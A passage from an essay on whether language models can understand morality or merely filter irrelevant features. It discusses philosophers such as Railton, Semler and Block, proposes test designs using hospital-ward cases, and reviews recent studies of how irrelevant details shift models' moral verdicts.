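Peter Railton, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, thinks machines might acquire this kind of inarticulate skill much as children do. In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020), he calls the goal "apt responsiveness to ethically relevant features", meaning a robust and reliable capacity to detect such features and respond to them appropriately. He doubts anybody could program it in as a set of principles, because the principles don't contain the understanding needed to apply them. One of his examples is knowing when circumstances have undermined a promise so far that it no longer binds. The nurse needs the same skill when a patient has obtained a promise by lying about symptoms.

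Railton models moral learning on language learning. Programs that learn to predict large bodies of text pick up grammatical structure that nobody taught them, and he suggests that a system that learned to predict people might pick up ethically relevant structure in the same way. Infants seem to do this. By the end of their first year they have begun to distinguish intentional from accidental acts, and at three or four they will resist an adult's rule that they think is harmful or unfair, and give that as their reason. If so, a learner can come to reject some of the verdicts it was given, as a system trained by prejudiced nurses would have to. But Railton also notes that infants come to favour people who are familiar or who seem to belong to their own group.

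He supports his picture of intuition with informal polls of his students about runaway trolleys. In his Beckon case, you can save five workers only by beckoning to a large man, who will step onto the track, stop the trolley and die. In Wave, you wave the five off the track, but a bystander also follows your gesture, steps onto the track and dies. Between 60% and 70% of the students say you shouldn't beckon, while 70% to 90% say you should wave. You don't touch anyone in either case, so the use of muscular force, which Greene identified as an influence on the Push verdict, can't explain the difference.

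Railton then asked the students how they would feel about a roommate who had done each of these things. Most said they would trust a roommate less for beckoning or pushing, but not for waving. He hypothesizes that people judge an act partly by imagining what sort of person would do it, without being aware of it. He admits that the polls are not controlled experiments. If he is right, though, people who seem to be reacting to something irrelevant may be responding to something relevant that they can't name.

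The weak point in Railton's proposal is the step from prediction to ethics. To predict how prejudiced nurses will behave, a learner has to represent patients' ethnic groups and give them considerable weight. Railton adds that the machine must give intrinsic weight to other people's goals when it chooses what to do. Much of the proposal's moral content comes from this condition, and a machine doesn't meet it by learning to predict people. Railton does not think the machine needs feelings. It could model another person's distress without reliving it, just as a program can translate "Où sont les neiges d'antan?" well, as "Where are the snows of yesteryear?", without feeling nostalgic.

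Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, are much more pessimistic. Writing about weapons that would choose whom to kill, they raise two objections. One is that nobody can codify moral judgement, so nobody can program it. They stress that particularists aren't the only ones who hold this view, since Mill and modern rule-consequentialists also say that applying rules takes judgement.

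Their other objection would apply even if a weapon made the same choices as a good soldier. They imagine a soldier who joins a just war because he hates an ethnic group and wants to kill its members, but who only ever kills legitimate targets. His reasons are appalling even though his choices are correct. They also think that we would be uneasy about deploying a sociopath who was unmoved by moral considerations, even if he behaved well, and that a machine is in a similar position. On the accounts they draw on, acting for a reason requires believing that something counts in favour of the act, or at least finding it salient in a certain way. They hold that artificial intelligence can do neither. They don't conclude that such weapons are always wrong, because making far fewer moral mistakes than soldiers do could outweigh the objection.

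The objection about codifying is weaker now than when it was made. Purves and colleagues had in mind machines with narrow expertise that couldn't hold a conversation, and they assumed that a programmer would have to write the rules. A trained network learns from cases instead and, as Guarini's point about surveyable standards suggests, may pick up a pattern that nobody could write down as principles.

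Semler similarly replies that a problem about codifying concerns how people program machines, not whether the machines are conscious. Semler also answers the objection about reasons. For Semler, responding to moral reasons means noticing the relevant features, treating them as counting for or against an action, and being disposed to decide differently if the reasons were different. None of these seems to require experience. Semler distinguishes responding to moral reasons from moral understanding, since a person could pick out reasons, weigh them and act on them by following a rulebook without seeing how they fit together. But Hills's six abilities don't seem to require experience either.

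Several philosophers disagree, including Carissa Véliz, who holds that a competent moral agent needs at least some sense of what pleasure and pain are like. Semler replies that people often understand the moral importance of experiences they can't have. For example, we can see why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer even if we have no idea what its suffering is like. As Semler concedes, everyone in such examples is conscious of something, so the examples don't show that a being with no experience at all could understand the moral importance of experiences. Semler is arguing about what is possible in principle and doesn't claim that any existing system has moral understanding.

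A system doesn't seem to need any particular feeling to see that a surname doesn't affect need. But if Véliz is right, a system that couldn't understand why losing a kidney is bad for Mrs Harding wouldn't really understand why her need counts. Its only reason for saying that her surname doesn't count would then be one it had taken from others.

### What behaviour can settle

Some of these disagreements have observable consequences. A system that has only learned to ignore surnames should make mistakes when the irrelevant feature is new, or when a surname becomes relevant. Experimenters can build both kinds of case, and Hills and Sliwa would both expect a system that understands why surnames are usually irrelevant to do better on them. Hills also expects such a system to be able to draw a verdict from a reason and give a reason for a verdict. If a system's stated reason for ignoring a surname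 is that it doesn't affect the patient's need, its verdict should change in a case where the surname does bear on the patient's need or safety. If the verdict stays the same, the stated reason wasn't why the system ignored the surname.

Results like these would distinguish Nadia from Ruth. They would also distinguish the soldier who hates an ethnic group from a decent soldier, because the two would behave differently if a legitimate target belonged to another group, or if an illegitimate target belonged to the hated group and nobody was watching.

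Semler uses the example of a philosopher's zombie, an imaginary being that works exactly as a human does but has no experiences. It would pass every test that a human passes. So people who think that understanding requires consciousness can accept a machine's perfect test results and still deny that it understands, and the results could not prove them wrong.

Motivation falls somewhere in between. If a nurse learns that the inspectors have stopped coming, her next few decisions may show whether she was giving the drug to the needier patient only because she feared them. A system that keeps choosing the needier patient under every such change has at least a stable disposition to do so, and Semler would count a stable enough disposition of the right kind as a desire that patients do well. Purves and colleagues would say that the system resembles the well-behaved sociopath, and they could say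 this even if it treated Harding and Bielski exactly as a nurse who cares about them would.

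## Experimental contrasts that could separate filtering from understanding

To tell whether a system is more like Nadia or Ruth, an examiner needs cases on which the two nurses would disagree. In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance from moral competence and argue that current tests of language models do not show competence.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the "facsimile problem" as the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes it as the possibility that a model imitates the surface of moral reasoning without having any stable commitments. A tester needs cases the model has never seen to check for recall, and many versions of the same case to check whether its commitments are stable.

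Well-known dilemmas work poorly for either purpose. According to UAB Reporter, language models have already seen them along with expert commentary, and psychologists designed many of the tests to expose human errors, which may differ from the errors models make. Haas and colleagues want new, adversarial questions that a model can't answer by guessing what the questioner would like to hear. Testers should also be able to vary each question's parameters, some morally relevant and some not. Haas and colleagues argue that competence is probably the best evidence that a system will perform reliably at scale, for instance in allocating organs for transplant. That seems right, because nobody can test in advance every case a transplant service will face.

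Haas and colleagues also raise the problem of pluralism. UAB Reporter stresses that moral standards vary between cultures and areas of life, so the right answer may depend on where the examiner lives. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* stresses that a model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives. Testers can partly avoid the variation in standards by choosing cases on which almost everyone agrees, as the ward examples below try to do. They can check whether a model switches between perspectives by asking the same question in several ways.

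### Irrelevant changes, and relevant ones to match

The simplest contrast changes only an irrelevant detail. In the original record, Harding needs the dose more, but the doctor has promised it to Bielski. The tester changes Tuesday to Thursday and asks again who should get the dose. A filter that ignores weekdays still gives it to Harding, and so does a nurse who understands why weekdays seldom matter. The contrast can therefore show that a system fails to filter out weekdays, but it can't show whether a system that does filter them out also understands why. A system that always picks the first patient on the list would also pass.

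*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) checks whether the moral features that a model identifies stay the same under changes that should not matter. It generates cases that vary in the kind of moral concern and in the social setting, which ranges from close relationships to distant ones. It avoids judging whether each response is correct, because marking thousands of answers by hand is slow, and a language model can only mark them if it is already morally sensitive, which the paper calls a bootstrapping problem. The method therefore needs no answer key, but somebody must still decide which changes shouldn't matter.

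Adding morally relevant changes exposes a system that always picks the first patient. The tester replaces one word, so that without the drug Harding will probably lose "a weekend" instead of "a kidney". Her need is now slight and the promise should outweigh it, so the dose should go to Bielski. Relevant changes tend to be longer when testers write them freely, and a system might react to the amount of new text, so the tester keeps this edit as short as the change of weekday.

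Even when the edits match in length, "kidney" is a more alarming word than "Tuesday". A further control therefore makes the same edit where it has no bearing on the dose. In the record, the porter's brother, who is in another country, will probably lose a kidney, and the tester replaces "kidney" with "weekend". If the verdict changes, the system is reacting to the word rather than to Harding's need.

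A system could pass this whole test without understanding anything. A learner that gave suitable fixed weights to need and to promises, and no weight to the weekday, would pass because the test includes no case in which the weekday matters.

### Reversal pairs

A reversal pair is two cases that share a feature which is relevant in one and irrelevant in the other. Suppose that Harding and Bielski need a drug equally, and a nurse receives one dose each morning. In the first case, the doctor has promised Harding Monday's dose and Bielski Tuesday's, so the nurse should give the dose to Harding on Monday and to Bielski on Tuesday. In the second case, the doctor has promised Harding Monday's newspaper and Bielski Tuesday's, so the nurse should toss a coin for the dose on either day.

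A filter that always ignores the day gets the first case wrong because it gives the same answer on Monday and Tuesday, while a filter that always responds to the day gets the second case wrong. Someone who understands what a promise does will change the verdict from Monday to Tuesday only when the promise is about the dose. The newspaper case also helps detect a system that merely matches words. "Monday" occurs next to Harding's name in both cases, so such a system would give her the dose in both.

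Berker (2007) notes in *Particular Reasons* that particularists think no finite formula can capture when a feature gives rise to a reason. The test doesn't depend on particularism, since generalists also accept that the weekday sometimes matters.

A system that has seen many dated promises may also succeed because it has learned to ignore the day unless it occurs in a promise about the thing in dispute. This filter is better than a rule that always ignores weekdays, and on this pair it gives the same answers as understanding would.

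### Features absent from training

Experimenters can rule out a learned exception by testing a feature that was absent from training. Suppose the hospital gives every patient a "tarn number", an invented term, and Harding's is 3 while Bielski's is 8. A filter that learned to ignore weekdays and surnames from past records has learned nothing about tarn numbers. It may ignore them, or it may treat 8 as better than 3 because higher scores went with stronger claims in its training cases. Someone who understands what gives a patient a claim will ask what the number measures, and will ignore it if it only records the order in which the beds arrived from the factory.

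A system that ignores the tarn number may simply be disregarding every word it doesn't recognise. So the tester adds a version in which the number measures how quickly a patient's kidneys are failing, and therefore should count. The two versions form a reversal pair built from a feature that no developer could have trained the system to ignore or to use.

A system can also fail because it hasn't learned that failing kidneys make the drug more urgent, which is a medical mistake rather than a moral one. The tester should ask separately whether failing kidneys affect the drug's urgency before drawing any moral conclusion from the wrong answer.

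### Misleading resemblance

Haas and colleagues' example of an adversarial question involves artificial insemination. UAB Reporter describes it as a father "becoming his own half-brother", though presumably the man becomes his child's half-brother, because his father supplied the sperm. The arrangement sounds like incest, and a system that judges cases by how they sound might condemn it for that reason, even though nobody has had sex with a relative. People may have other doubts about it, such as what the parents should tell the child.

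Moore and Gottlieb's lecture slides, *Moral evaluations*, contrast two cases. A man who wants a child is infertile and does not know it, and his father agrees to help. In one version, the father insists on having intercourse with the man's wife and asks her to hide it from her husband. In the other, he donates sperm through a licensed clinic, with full disclosure and everyone's explicit consent. Most people would judge the two very differently. But sex, secrecy and consent all change at once, so a system that condemns only the first version might be responding to any of them, or to the reassuring word "licensed". Adding more versions would help to separate these possibilities, such as one in which the father donates through a clinic but he and the wife hide the donation from the husband.

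In a misleading case on the ward, a nurse might open Bielski's locker while he is asleep and take his tablets because the manufacturer has just announced that the batch is contaminated. She leaves a note telling him so. A filter that has learned from cases of theft will tend to classify her action as wrong, since most people who take things from a sleeping patient's locker are stealing. Someone who understands why stealing is wrong will see that she is protecting him.

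A system that is lenient towards nurses would also approve, so the test needs a case that misleads in the opposite direction. This time the nurse wakes Bielski, politely asks for his tablets, says she has to check them, and thanks him. She then sells them. The whole conversation resembles good care, so a system that judges by resemblance will tend to approve.

### A reason taught and then cancelled

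The last contrast changes the significance of a single feature. Harding needs the dose more than Bielski does. Harding wears a yellow wristband and Bielski wears a white one. At first the record doesn't explain the colours, so the dose should go to Harding. Then the tester adds that a yellow band marks a dangerous allergy to the drug, so the dose should go to Bielski. Finally, the tester adds that a clerk put the two patients' bands on the wrong wrists. This means Bielski has the allergy, so the dose should go to Harding again.

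A filter that has learned to ignore clothing and accessories picks Harding at every stage, so it fails at the second, where the mistake could kill her. A system that has learned only the rule "yellow means no drug" fails at the last stage, because it still withholds the drug from the patient who happens to be wearing yellow. A system that understands why the band mattered should base its verdict on the allergy, since the band was only ever a sign of it. This directly tests whether a system stops relying on a conclusion when the reason for it turns out to be false.

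The correct sequence of answers is Harding, Bielski, Harding. A system could produce it without following the reasoning, either by changing its answer whenever a new message arrives or by treating every report of a mistake as an order to undo the previous step. Two variations guard against these shortcuts. In one, the clerk mixed up the breakfast trays instead of the wristbands, and the dose should stay with Bielski. In the other, the clerk handed out the wristbands at random to everyone on the ward. The nurse then cannot tell who is allergic, so she should give the drug to neither patient until she has checked, but a system that merely undoes the previous step will give it to Harding.

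### Counting the answers

Suppose a tester makes 100 irrelevant changes and 100 relevant ones that ought to reverse the verdict. The tester also gives each system 100 unchanged cases a second time. The numbers below are invented.

| System | Verdict changed after an irrelevant change | Verdict changed after a relevant change | Verdict changed when asked again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes its answer | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
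| Changes too readily | 60 of 100 | 88 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Discriminates | 8 of 100 | 85 of 100 | 5 of 100 |

The system that never changes its answer would score highest on a test that used only irrelevant changes, and the one that changes its answer too readily would score highest on a test that used only relevant changes. Subtracting the irrelevant column from the relevant one gives 0, 28 and 77, which puts the systems in a sensible order.

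The right-hand column is the noise floor, which is how often a system changes its answer when the input stays the same. Subtracting it leaves 50 changes out of 100 that the irrelevant edits can explain in the system that changes its answers too readily, and 3 out of 100 in the one that discriminates between relevant and irrelevant edits. With samples of this size, a difference of 3 could easily be due to chance, so the tester has no good evidence that irrelevant edits affect the second system.

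Simple subtraction is a little unfair to a system on the relevant changes, because noise sometimes cancels a change that the system would otherwise have made. If there are only two possible verdicts and every case is equally noisy, a better estimate is

$$d=\frac{c-n}{1-2n}$$

where $c$ is the observed rate of change, $n$ is the noise floor and $d$ is the rate that the edits themselves produce. For the discriminating system, this gives about 3% for irrelevant changes and 89% for relevant ones.

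Real models differ a great deal in how noisy their answers are. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) gave three models the same moral prompts again after days or weeks. Two Claude models, Haiku and Sonnet 4.5, repeated their answers 97.5% and 98.8% of the time, but a third model, Luna, repeated its answers only 85.6% of the time. If Luna changed 14 out of 100 verdicts when the weekday in the prompts was changed, the cause would probably be this noise rather than the weekday.

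The noise floor also has to be calculated for the same quantity that the tester reports. Luna changed about one answer in seven, but its average score for one of the tendencies the paper measured moved by only 0.001, because changes in opposite directions cancelled out. The noise floors in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) are low for the same reason. When the researchers repeated their baseline runs on a set of triage choices, the average rate of choosing one side drifted by 1.1 percentage points, compared with shifts of 15.0 points when they added something to influence the model. Both figures are changes in an average, so comparing them is fair, but it would be wrong to subtract 1.1 points from a count of individual verdicts that changed.

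Some cases are noisier than others, although the formula assumes they are all equally noisy. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) measured how much each model's verdict varied when researchers asked about the same scenario repeatedly. Edits were more likely to change the verdict in scenarios where verdicts already varied more, with correlations ranging from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek. A tester who measures noise on easy cases and then edits hard ones will therefore attribute some of the noise to the edits. To avoid this, the tester can ask about each case several times before editing it.

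A fourth system is a fixed filter that responds to need and promises and ignores surnames, weekdays and wristbands wherever they occur. If the 100 irrelevant changes involve only those three features, the filter can match the discriminating system exactly, with 8 verdict changes for irrelevant features, 85 for relevant ones and a noise floor of 5. The tester therefore gives both systems 50 reversal pairs. Each pair contains two cases, and the same feature is relevant in only one of them. The tester changes that feature in both cases, and a system passes only if it changes its verdict in the case where the feature is relevant and keeps it in the other. These numbers are also invented.

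| System | Kept its verdict where the feature is irrelevant | Changed its verdict where the feature is relevant | Passed the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed filter | 47 of 50 | 3 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| Discriminates | 47 of 50 | 42 of 50 | 40 of 50 |

The fixed filter passed two pairs, about what noise alone would produce (0.05 × 0.95 × 50 ≈ 2.4). A system that changed its verdict at random half the time would pass 12 or 13 pairs, so chance is not a plausible explanation for 40 passes.

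### Why a single contrast proves little

Philosophers also use contrasts like these, usually to find out what matters rather than to test anyone. *The Significance of Value Additivity* (Brown, 2020) recounts the best-known example, from James Rachels. One man drowns his cousin. Another sets out to drown his cousin, finds him already drowning, and lets him die. The second man seems no better than the first. Rachels concludes that the bare difference between killing and letting die doesn't matter morally here, and so doesn't matter in euthanasia either.

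Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, attacked this style of argument. As Brown explains it, Kagan's objection is that such arguments depend on a hidden assumption that value is additive, meaning that the value of the whole is the sum of each factor's separate contribution. If that were true, a factor that contributed nothing in one pair of cases would contribute nothing anywhere. But factors may combine in ways other than addition.

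A patient's claim to a drug is a plain example. Suppose its strength is the patient's need multiplied by the chance that the drug will work:

$$\text{claim}=\text{need}\times\text{chance that the drug works}$$

If a patient's body cannot absorb the drug, the chance that it will help is zero. Raising this patient's need from 2 to 8 leaves the claim at zero, and a tester who looked only at this patient would conclude that need is irrelevant. For a patient with a chance of one half, the same change raises the claim from 1 to 4.

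A test showing that a system correctly ignores the weekday in one record is very weak evidence that it will treat weekdays correctly in others. A tester has to repeat the contrast in many different records, and even a large number may not be enough. If the weekday matters in 5% of the records on a ward, a random sample of 20 records has a 36% chance of containing none of them. With 60 records, the chance falls to about 5%. Choosing the records deliberately takes far fewer tests than random sampling, provided the tester can think of the ways a weekday might matter.

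A good set of reversal pairs should also include cases in which a feature that usually matters, such as need or a promise, makes no difference. A system that always gives a drug to the sicker patient will pass most tests of sensitivity to need, but it will also give the drug to a sicker patient who cannot absorb it.

Brown thinks additivity is a significant constraint only where the parts of a thing can exist independently, as a tabletop can exist without the table, and not for abstract parts such as propositions. One might therefore be able to divide the ward case into parts whose values do add up, perhaps by treating "needs a drug that can help" as a single part. A single contrast would still not be enough, because the tester would have to vary both need and the chance of a benefit to discover that they belong together.

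### The lookup table

A sceptic can grant all of this and still say that a system needs only a bigger filter to pass better tests. A system with one exception for dated promises, another for wristbands that a clerk has mixed up, and so on, will pass every test on the list. At the extreme, it could store the right answer to every case.

Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) gives the classic version of this argument. Two people could type only finitely many different conversations in an hour. Imagine that a team of programmers lists all those in which one party's remarks are sensible. When a questioner types a sentence, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with it and types the next line. When the questioner replies, the machine finds one that begins with all three lines, and so on. The machine would respond sensibly to anything, yet Block says it has "the intelligence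 of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processes that produce it.

The contrasts above cannot distinguish this machine from a system that understands, because its list includes every conversation in which a tester invents a tarn number or cancels the meaning of a wristband, along with a suitable reply. Block mentions the estimate that an hour's conversation would require about $10^{1500}$ entries, far more than there are particles in the universe, but his argument depends only on such a machine being logically possible.

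Philosophers have objected to the argument in several ways. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, points out that someone could produce the lookup table by automatically transforming a program that models a human mind, which would make the table an optimised version of that program. Anyone willing to credit the original program with thoughts should be willing to credit the table with them too. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, goes further and argues that cognition depends only on how a brain's outputs vary with its inputs, whatever happens in between. *Behaviorism and psychologism* accepts that Block's machine lacks intelligence but holds that its linguistic behaviour, rather than its internal processes, shows this.

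If Pelczar is right, a system whose dispositions matched Nadia's in every possible case would have whatever understanding she has, and the sceptic's objection would fail. But testers don't have to settle that dispute, because they have only a few hundred answers from a real system and want to know what best explains them. A complete table is not a plausible explanation. Even for ward records with only 100 yes-or-no features, it would need $2^{100}$ entries, or about $1.3\times10^{30}$. A real system that does well on cases drawn from across that range must be using a far more compact method. McDermott mentions a proposal by Dowe and Hajek to make this a formal requirement, so that a program passes only if it is of reasonable size and compresses its information about the world.

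A partial table combined with some general tricks is a more realistic rival. Block suggests that such a hybrid might do as well as most people in conversation. In another of his examples, Jones appears to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once, but he is only copying each one's moves against the other. A language model that repeats a philosopher's published verdict on a published dilemma is in much the same position. Taking away one of the grandmasters would expose Jones, and the equivalent test for a language model is a case on which nobody has published a verdict.

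Testers can try to ensure this by controlling what the system sees in training. Where developers allow it, they can search the training data for similar cases. Otherwise, they can write new cases after training has ended, keep them private, and compare the results with those on published cases of the same structure and difficulty. A much lower score on the new cases suggests that the system was recalling the published ones. The strongest control is to train a system from scratch on records that contain no dated promises, and then test it on the dose that the doctor promised for Tuesday. This is practical for a small network, but it would cost far too much for a leading language model, and promises are so common in ordinary writing that nobody could remove them all.

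Transfer tests check whether a system can apply the same reasoning in unfamiliar settings. If a system has learned that dates in promises can matter, the tester replaces the date with something else. The doctor promises Bielski whichever dose arrives in a blue box, or the dose that arrives while the radio is playing a waltz. The colour of a box and the tune on the radio are normally irrelevant, but a promise can make either decisive. A nurse who understands promises knows this without having seen an example. The tester can also replace the wristbands with tags on cars aboard a ferry. A yellow tag means that a car is leaking fuel, but then it turns out that a sailor has swapped the tags. If a system handles the original dose and wristband cases but fails on these new ones, its filter was narrower than it looked.

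These controls can make it implausible that a system passes by storing a large collection of exceptions, but they don't fully answer the objection. The system might have learned from regularities in a huge amount of text that a promise can make any fact important, and that a sign stops mattering when it no longer indicates anything. This could be called a very general filter, but if it correctly works out whether new features bear on anyone's claim across unfamiliar cases, it does most of what Nadia does. Learning this from examples doesn't count against the system, since Nadia presumably learned it that way too.

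Block is also still right that two systems could give the same answers to every question anyone ever asks them but produce them in different ways, and that only one of them might be working anything out. If that difference matters, as Block thinks it does, testers have to examine a system's internal processes as well as its verdicts.

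## What happens when irrelevant material is added to a case

Four studies from 2025 and 2026 test the simplest of these contrasts on language models by adding irrelevant material to a moral case or changing irrelevant details already in it. Their conclusions look incompatible. In two studies the irrelevant material makes the models' answers substantially worse, in a third it matters much less than how the tester asks the question, and in the fourth it barely affects the moral content of the answers.

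Most earlier tests could not have detected any harm from irrelevant material. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* repeats a complaint from *Beyond Verdicts*, a 2026 review by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, that researchers test models on highly curated cases. Kilov and colleagues point out that the writer of a curated case removes irrelevant details, describes what remains with loaded verbs such as "steal" or "save", and ends with a question that announces a dilemma. Readers assume that people mention things for a reason, so whatever remains seems to matter.

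That last point is a problem for the newer tests too, because putting the weather back into a case gives the model some evidence that the weather matters.

### Published cases and new ones

Kilov and colleagues gave models and people five tasks for each case: list the morally relevant features, say how important each one is, explain why it matters, reach an overall judgement, and say what further information would help. Their first experiment used 12 published cases, including the story of Heinz and the overpriced drug. Nearly 600 online judges then compared answers in pairs and chose the better one for each task.

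A statistical model turned these choices into a score, $\beta$, for each language model, with the answers of lay people fixed at zero. The score gives the chance that a judge prefers the model's answer to the lay person's:

$$P(\text{model preferred})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta}}$$

The second experiment used 12 new cases, in which the relevant features were mixed with irrelevant detail. Converting the published scores for the first task, listing the relevant features, gives these chances:

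| Model | Published cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No significant difference |
| o1 | 56% | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

On the published cases, every model did at least as well as lay people on all five tasks. On the new cases, three models did worse than lay people at finding the relevant features, and two of those, Claude and Gemini, also did worse at weighing them. Kilov and colleagues call this a "striking reversal". Claude and DeepSeek did go from doing better than lay people to doing worse, but the differences are modest, and even Claude's answer would beat the lay person's about four times in ten.

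The models had no significant trouble giving reasons for the features they had listed or combining them into a conclusion, and Gemini was better than lay people at noticing missing information. This suggests that the difficulty was in picking out what mattered. But each later task depended on the features listed in the first, so the experiment couldn't test the tasks separately.

The answers from "lay people" in these comparisons were also better than average. In the first experiment, four to six people answered each case and the researchers kept the best answer, but they used each model's first answer. They chose the human answers the same way in the second experiment. This raised the standard for the models in both experiments, so it doesn't by itself explain why they did worse in the second.

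Irrelevant detail may not explain it either, because the two sets of cases differed in other ways. The models had probably read some of the published cases during training, but could not have read the new ones. The judges also differed, mostly from North America in the first experiment and mostly British in the second. To isolate the effect of the detail, the researchers would have needed a version of each new case without it.

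They also collected answers from professional philosophers for the second experiment, and again kept the best one for each case. The judges rated these no higher than the lay answers on any task. Moral philosophers may be no better at this, which would fit the finding that the order of trolley cases sways them as much as it does other people. Or lay judges may be unable to recognise a better moral analysis, in which case their ratings of the models are less informative too.

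### Stories told before the case

Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, compared responses to the same case with and without irrelevant material. They drew on situationism, the psychological view that trivial circumstances, such as the smell of cinnamon rolls, strongly influence how people behave. They collected 60 "moral distractors", half of them short stories and half pictures, split equally among pleasant, neutral and unpleasant. In one unpleasant story, a drunk man who smells of urine grabs your sleeve outside a railway station. In a neutral one, you brush out an elaborate hairdo after a party. They left out severe events such as a death in the family, since grief might excuse somebody from a duty.

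In the main test, a story came first, then the word "Later", then a choice between two actions. About half of the choices were clear-cut, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run. The researchers read off the probability that the model gave to each option and calculated

$$\text{MMAP}=\frac{p(a_f)}{p(a_f)+p(a_v)}$$

where $a_f$ is the action that follows a moral rule and $a_v$ is the one that violates it. MMAP stands for "marginal moral action probability". Because the method reads probabilities directly and does not sample answers, it largely avoids the noise that comes from asking the same question twice. The averages for the clear-cut choices were as follows.

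| Model | No story | Pleasant story | Neutral story | Unpleasant story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.6% | 98.1% | 97.9% | 95.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.2% | 74.7% | 75.7% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 98.0% | 99.1% | 98.8% | 86.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 98.8% |

The paper's headline result, a drop of over 30%, comes from Llama, a three-billion-parameter model that is very small by current standards. Its average score fell by about 30 percentage points after unpleasant stories and about 20 after neutral ones, so most of the drop came from putting any story before the question. Qwen is better evidence that emotional content matters, because its score fell by 12 points after unpleasant stories but did not fall after neutral ones. GPT-4.1's score fell by only one point, but its probability of choosing the wrong action rose from about 1 in 550 to 1 in 80.

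A model's probability of giving Harding the dose can fall without its verdict changing. If it drops from 96% to 67% in every case, the model still favours Harding. But an average of 67% could also come from a model that stays certain about most cases and switches sides on the rest, and the difference would matter a great deal on a ward.

Pictures had much weaker effects. In the two models that Shaw and colleagues tested with pictures, unpleasant ones lowered the average by at most about one point.

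The researchers also asked the four models to judge other people's conduct. On 500 short descriptions of everyday acts, Qwen's average probability of answering "It's wrong" was 12% without a story, 17% after a neutral one and 33% after an unpleasant one. Shaw and colleagues compare this pattern to an experiment in which disgusting stimuli made people less approving of gay marriage. The comparison is weak because larger reviews have found little or no effect of incidental disgust on people's moral judgements, so Qwen may have a weakness that people hardly share.

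GPT-4.1's probability of answering "It's wrong" rose from 29% to 32% after pleasant stories, 35% after neutral ones and 33% after unpleasant ones. All three increases are statistically significant, but mood can't explain why the neutral stories had the largest effect. On 250 longer disputes from Reddit, no kind of story significantly changed how often GPT-4.1 gave any verdict.

The small models behaved oddly on the Reddit disputes. Qwen's probability of blaming only the person who had written the post fell from 49% to 22% after neutral stories and to 12% after unpleasant ones, so unpleasant stories made it more lenient towards the writer. The form of the prompt may have contributed, because the story was in the second person and the prompt then continued awkwardly with "Later, you are a tool for evaluating moral dilemmas".

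The main test has a related weakness, because it asks which action you *would* take, not which you should. Being grabbed by a drunk doesn't change what you owe the victim of a hit-and-run, but it might change what you would do. When the researchers let Qwen reason before answering, it wrote in one case that a bad experience with an untidy roommate might have put the user in a bad mood and affected the decision. Such reasoning is sensible for predicting a character's behaviour but not for deciding what is right. Shaw and colleagues similarly suggest that stories in the training text may often use a bad experience to excuse bad conduct, which could explain their results.

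They then told the models to ignore morally irrelevant context. They conclude that this doesn't help consistently and that the biases are "deeply embedded", but their figures for unpleasant stories vary widely between models.

| Model | Points lost without the instruction | Points lost with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 29.7 | 31.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 11.9 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

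Qwen could evidently identify the stories as irrelevant when instructed to, so its bias wasn't very deep. The instruction didn't help Llama, which fits the suspicion that it was losing track of the question. Letting Qwen reason also cut its loss from 7.4 points to 1.2, though this test covered only one model and 50 cases.

Larger models in the same family were not consistently more stable. The one-billion-parameter Llama lost only three points after unpleasant stories, far less than the larger Llama. But it started at 65%, not far above guessing, so its score had less room to fall.

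### Small edits to real disputes

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* uses harder cases than a hit-and-run. It draws them from 2,939 posts on a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eleven altered versions of each post. Four other language models then assigned fault to the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or asked for more information. Two reviewers checked 100 of the altered posts and agreed that all of them preserved the central conflict.

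Three of the alterations were surface edits, which removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail, or added an irrelevant one such as "The weather that day was unusually warm for the season". These changed 7.5% of verdicts. To check whether this was noise, the researchers had each model judge every original post three times. The three verdicts differed on 4% to 13% of posts, depending on the model, and the paper concludes that the effect of surface edits is largely within this range.

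That comparison understates how much the edits affect the models' verdicts. An edited post counts as changed if a single verdict on it differs from the model's usual verdict on the original, but an original post counts as noisy if any of three verdicts differs from the others, which happens more often. Suppose a model gives its usual verdict on a case 90% of the time and the same alternative verdict the other 10%. A single new run will differ from the usual verdict 10% of the time, but three runs will fail to agree 27% of the time.

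When a case has two plausible verdicts, the comparable noise is between a third and two-thirds of the published figure. The last column below shows the results of this rough correction.

| Model | Changed by surface edits | Changed by a new viewpoint | Published noise floor | Comparable noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 3.9% | 1.3–2.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 6.2% | 2.1–4.1% |
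| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 9.8% | 3.3–6.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 13.4% | 4.5–8.9% |

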